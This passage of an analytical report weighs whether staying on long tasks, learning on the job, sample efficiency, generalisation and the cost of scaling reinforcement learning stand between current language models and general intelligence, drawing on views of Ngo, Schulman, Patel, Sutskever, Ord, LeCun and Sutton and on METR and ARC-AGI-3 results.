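### Staying on a goal and finishing the work

This report has so far used "coherence" in the narrow sense of staying on one goal over many steps. Schulman meant it in this sense too, since he named long-term coherence as one weakness among several.

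In the broad sense, coherence means being able to finish anything a person could finish in a given time. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a definition along these lines in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task.

| Time the experts have | Examples of what the system must do better |
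|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, diagnose patients, write short articles |
| 1 day | Review scientific papers, develop new apps, negotiate business deals |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write an operating system, make scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

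If coherence means being a $t$-AGI for a long enough $t$, the claim that it is enough for general capability is true by definition, but not very informative. A one-year AGI must already have good judgement and be able to learn a new field, because experts use both within a year. If coherence only means staying on a goal, the claim could be false, because staying on a goal may be necessary for general capability but not sufficient.

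METR's time horizon resembles Ngo's $t$ but is narrower and less demanding, because the tasks are mostly technical and a model only has to succeed at half of those of a given length, not do better work than most experts. A model can therefore have a horizon of many hours and still not be a one-hour AGI. In early 2023, Ngo thought that one-hour AGI was a couple of years away. Two years later, METR measured a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This fits his prediction well for software but doesn't show that the model beat experts at an hour of legal or medical work.

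Patel moved between the two senses in his questions to Schulman. He began with models that lose track of a project's broader goals, which is a lack of narrow coherence. He then asked what would remain once models could "plan for a year and execute projects that take that long". If they could do that for every kind of project, hardly anything would remain. Schulman answered that other deficits would still cause models to get stuck or make bad decisions, which makes sense only if coherence is meant narrowly. Ngo also uses the word "coherence" itself narrowly, for one of the hard problems in getting models to do long tasks.

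### Why longer tasks might go a long way

Schulman's most optimistic argument came from how people plan. He thought people probably use the same mental machinery to think about next month, next year and a hundred years from now, since language can describe any of these timescales. If models work the same way, he said, there might be a threshold beyond which they can handle much longer tasks without separate training for each new length.

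METR's data show rapid growth but no obvious jump of this kind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that models may get worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel takes this as a sign that training on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. A fairer test of Schulman's idea would be to train a model only on tasks of up to a day and then give it month-long ones. If it did much worse than its failure rate on day-long tasks would predict, the abilities it learned from shorter tasks would not be enough for month-long ones.

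Forecasters often extrapolate the length of tasks that models can complete without addressing the mechanism. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The table starts from METR's lower bound of 16 hours in spring 2026 and compares a doubling time of 4.25 months, the middle of that range, with the older trend of seven months.

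| Task length at 50% success | Doubling every 4.25 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |

These dates apply to the kind of task METR uses, if the trend continues. Extending them to general capability means assuming that other kinds of work will follow and that a year is long enough. Ngo argues that people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. But in mathematics, finding the right way to split a problem is often the hardest part, and it may take years.

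Coherence could also lead to general capability indirectly, if agents that are good enough at long programming and research tasks invent whatever else is required. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, made this argument in a comment on Patel (2025). Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. The commenter expected this by the end of 2028, because AI programmers would by then have sped up research. On this view, coherence only has to be enough for AI research, not for general capability. The two rejected papers are evidence against this for models of mid-2026. Stronger evidence would be agents writing nearly all of a laboratory's code while the rate of new ideas, such as better learning algorithms, stayed the same.

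### Taste, ambiguity and access

When Patel pressed him on what would be missing, Schulman suggested that human experts might have better taste and deal better with ambiguity, especially in research. He added that a model might face mundane barriers, such as being unable to use software made for people, act in the physical world or get access to what it needs. He also said that models of the time struggled to think hard and pay attention to what users asked of them.

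The argument from taste assumes that practice at finishing tasks doesn't teach a model which tasks are worth finishing. The research agents' failures fit this assumption well, as does the drop in models' performance when instructions arrive in pieces. The best reply is that models' judgement is also improving. Anthropic's figures on choosing the next research step suggest this, though they cover only single steps at one company. Schulman's list would look out of date if reviewers who didn't know who wrote each paper rated agents' open-ended projects as highly as those of experienced researchers, and if no person had chosen the agents' direction or discarded their bad projects.

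He thought the mundane barriers would probably not last long, but two years later the Dwarkesh Podcast essay still described progress on computer use as slow. This is surprising because success is often easy to check, for example by whether an ordered item arrived. Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt it from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each have a copy of a code project, but they can't all practise the checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would block them. Developers can build replicas of websites, although Patel says this still takes a lot of manual work. Better coding agents could build them faster, so this barrier may still be temporary.

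### Learning on the job

In June 2025, Patel argued that models' most important deficit was that they don't improve with practice as employees do. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, and rated models at about 5 out of 10 on short tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Those tasks need little coherence in either sense. His human editors had become much better by noticing small things about his audience and taste, while each model started every session with the same abilities.

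Patel compares the usual remedy, better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student. No student will play well from reading the notes, however good they become. Models do learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, a model began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

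This is one user's experience with models that are now more than a year old, on tasks where quality is a matter of taste. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, made a more general form of the argument in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He said that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning throughout their lives. He imagines a future system as an eager 15-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that can do every job. By that standard, broad knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be general.

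Critics have answered that models can get by with written memory and longer contexts. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model could keep six months of experience in its context. Patel's figures for Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, allow a rough estimate of the memory this would take. The model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. At 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 hours of work is roughly two million tokens, or 640 gigabytes. Video takes about a million tokens an hour, so recording those hours would need around 320 terabytes for every employee the model replaced. Storing the text is already conceivable, especially since newer designs compress this memory, but storing a complete record is not.

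Summaries are smaller but lose details. Patel says Claude Code sometimes reversed an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He accepts that summaries work better in software, where most of what matters is already text. The written guide for translating Bun is a good example. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, its author objects more radically that the true explanation of something really new lies far outside what a model trained by imitation can consider, so a longer context won't help. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to patients who can't form new memories, but suggests that methods for updating the weights may be closer than most people assume.

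Lambert gives a different reply in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. As developers run reinforcement learning for longer, they can release intermediate versions more often, which gives users something like continual learning. Chat memory, which lets a model look up earlier corrections, can provide some of what is missing. He doubts that scaling current methods will produce true continual learning, but in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* he says that it doesn't matter for the path AI is on, and that what we already have is AGI. His disagreement with Patel is therefore partly about what "AGI" means.

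Frequent retraining works well for lessons that many users share. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the code-completion model in Cursor, a programming tool, learns continuously from over 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which edits people accept. It doesn't learn how one company's departments work together. Updating the weights separately for each company is difficult because a single workplace provides little data and training on new material can damage what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic interference. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026) discusses catastrophic interference, but also argues that the field has concentrated on the wrong problems.

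Developers could also teach models the necessary skills once, before release, instead of having each copy learn them on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel agrees that this makes sense for browsers and terminals, but argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to a company and its circumstances. He is probably right, but continual learning need not be the main obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's 2025 essay that people may learn at work in a way much like reinforcement learning, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree. He also thought that light fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcasting problem, and that on many tasks models were held back simply by being weak agents.

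A company could test how much learning on the job matters by keeping one agent for six months, with its memory, and comparing it with a fresh copy of the same model that gets only the company's ordinary documents. Patel expects the experienced agent to gain little compared with a human recruit. His argument would fail if, by the end, the agent needed corrections as rarely as the recruit without any change to its weights. Existing tests can't settle the question. A speaker named Asawa argued at a 2026 conference that remembering a fact doesn't prove that a model has learned to perform better, and that it is hard to find tasks that are new to models that have read much of the internet (AI Engineer, 2026).

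### How much data a skill takes

A year after his essay on learning at work, Patel put the problem in terms of data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but self-driving car companies have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting everything the teenager had seen before.

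These ratios exaggerate the gap for any one skill, because a model learns dozens of languages and many professions from its data, and no person does. Patel's evidence from after pre-training is stronger. Companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, even for polishing Word documents, and reinforcement learning may take hundreds of attempts at each task. A person with a general education doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language. But job advertisements only show how much data companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. Models have sometimes needed little data in experiments on narrow problems. For example, 100 examples were enough for Qu's models to start combining skills.

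Perhaps larger models will close the gap. Patel uses the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper to argue that they can't. It predicts a model's loss $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. When developers divide their computing power between size and data in the best way, the size term is $0.28/0.34$, or 82 per cent, of the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would then need only

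$$1.82^{-1/0.28} \approx 0.12$$

of the data, a saving of about 8.5 times. Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny compared with a gap of thousands or millions. The calculation holds for one design of model and for average loss on text. It doesn't say how many examples a pre-trained model needs to pick up a new skill, and both the chess experiments and those on mathematics found that better pre-training helps with that.

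Inherited knowledge can't easily explain the human advantage either. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, too little to store anything like the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution supplied a good way of learning instead. Sutskever similarly argues that we may have inherited a lot of help with driving, because our ancestors needed to see and move, but that nobody inherited an aptitude for programming, which people still learn efficiently.

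Patel also gives the best reply to his own argument. A person who had to read every public code project before becoming a competent programmer would never earn back the cost of the training, but an AI developer can spread that cost over billions of sessions. The gap in sample efficiency does little harm where practice tasks are cheap to produce, as they are for much office work. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay went further and compared the focus on sample efficiency to the career mistake of working on your weaknesses instead of making the most of your strengths.

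The reply fails for skills that can't be practised in bulk. No developer can run the same election a thousand times to find out which speech won it, and a new business may take years to succeed or fail. Models might instead practise in simulations that they build themselves. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, learned Atari games from two hours of play, and could probably beat a human beginner who had practised as long. But it played dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one, and a court or a market would be far harder to simulate. Sample efficiency would no longer be a convincing obstacle if a model became as good as an experienced trial lawyer after roughly as many cases as the lawyer had handled, without practising on thousands of artificial ones.

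### Whether practice generalises

Sutskever regards poor generalisation as the most fundamental problem. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so.

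Sutskever's evidence is that models score well on benchmarks but do worse in ordinary use. In his example, a model introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. The model stays on its goal throughout, so more coherence in this narrow sense would only prolong the cycle. Sutskever suggests that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, or that developers unintentionally design training environments to resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He offers no measurements to support either conjecture. Models have since become better at recovering from errors in long projects, so his example now looks less typical.

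Ord similarly suspects that reinforcement learning produces narrower gains than pre-training, because each attempt provides little information. This is plausible, but little information doesn't necessarily mean narrow gains, since a few bits could in principle strengthen a habit that helps everywhere, such as checking one's work. The experiments by Xi and colleagues give his hypothesis some support, since their agents improved far more in the environment they trained in than in others.

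But each of those agents trained in a single environment. Leading laboratories are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will teach general habits, including how to make progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay calls this an open question, and asks whether an agent trained that way could have run Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate campaign or built SpaceX. Lambert was also sceptical, and suspected that products such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web for long periods, had learned to do individual steps more reliably, while prompting put the steps together. The 75-turn agent of Tai and colleagues shows that developers can train on the final result of longer attempts, but not that the skills transfer.

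The most direct evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in 2026 that puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so it has to find out both by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, defines intelligence as "skill acquisition efficiency", as Interconnects notes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while the best model at the March release scored about 0.5 per cent. The foundation's later *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the standard harness, which is the same surrounding software for every model, so this is the fair comparison with the March score. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

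This result overturns the claim that language models can't work out an unfamiliar environment from their own experience. It also shows that a near-zero score on a new benchmark proves little. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* described early results on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, as mostly a flat line, because every GPT model up to GPT-4.5 scored zero and the first reasoning models scored less than 5 per cent. A commenter replied that a rise from 0.8 to 4 per cent in about a year is what fast growth looks like at the start. Describing early results on the newer benchmark as a flat line would have been wrong within six months.

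Several of the earlier arguments still stand, however. Astra learned within a session, and nothing in the result suggests that it kept what it learned afterwards. The environments are small, respond immediately and can be restarted, which makes them very different from a business or an election. Keeping the test environments secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers may still have trained on similar games, so the result doesn't fully answer Sutskever's complaint about training environments that resemble tests. The large gap between the two September scores suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in managing the context, which supports the view that better memory will make up for fixed weights.

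A harder test would be to fix the training first and choose the work to test the model on afterwards. If a model trained only on software, mathematics and games improved as much at, say, managing a building site as in those fields, that would seriously weaken both Sutskever's argument and Ord's.

### Whether reinforcement learning can keep scaling

Even if broad practice generalises, it may become too expensive. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. When the model used 100 times as much computing power to answer, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. When OpenAI used 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. That gain is about half as large, so going from 20 to 80 per cent through training would take two such increases, or 10,000 times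 as much computing power.

Ord then compares this with pre-training, where computing power grew roughly 100-fold with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Other researchers had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times as much computing power when answering to match the gain from one such step. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that for the same gain, so it would take about $1{,}000^2$, or a million, times as much training.

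Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that cost, a factor of 5.5. Ord believed that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point, and that cheap scaling was nearly over. The remaining option would be to let models think for longer, which developers have to pay for at every use.

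Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but disputes both of Ord's conclusions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. One newer training method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, reaching about 27 per cent took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year.

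At the faster rate, a piece of work that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. This is a good reply to the claim that long thinking will remain too expensive, though Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use. Falling prices are not evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more general.

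Progress since Ord's essay has not slowed as one might have expected. METR's horizon for the best model more than quadrupled in well under a year. But that could be due to better pre-training, better algorithms or longer thinking, all of which are compatible with Ord's estimate. To refute it, a laboratory would have to publish scores from before and after a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, with answer length held constant. The gain would have to be clearly larger than the one from thinking three times as long.

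### Objections to language models as such

LeCun's objection would apply even if training were cheap and errors didn't accumulate. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that intelligent systems need to understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that language models do these things in a primitive way at best. He still held this view in September 2026, when Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

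LeCun's premise that language models can reason and plan only in a primitive way is now hard to defend, since they complete software tasks that take a professional two working days. The lack of lasting memory is the problem Patel also raises. On the physical world, the comparison with people favours LeCun. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while AI systems still struggle with open-ended tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations. But this doesn't show that general intelligence requires rich sensory data. Patel points out that people who are blind or deaf from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. They do have bodies and other senses, so Patel's point weakens LeCun's premise without refuting it. A model trained mainly on text that learned to control a new robot in a few hours would be much stronger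 evidence against it.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects more to the idea of a finished model than to language. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must constantly update its picture of it. He puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, though that page gives no method for measuring this, and he has founded a company to build the alternative. His argument applies to any system with fixed weights, but not to a language model that kept learning. It would be much weaker if a model with fixed weights could keep doing a job well for several years as the job changed, relying only on its notes and on looking things up.
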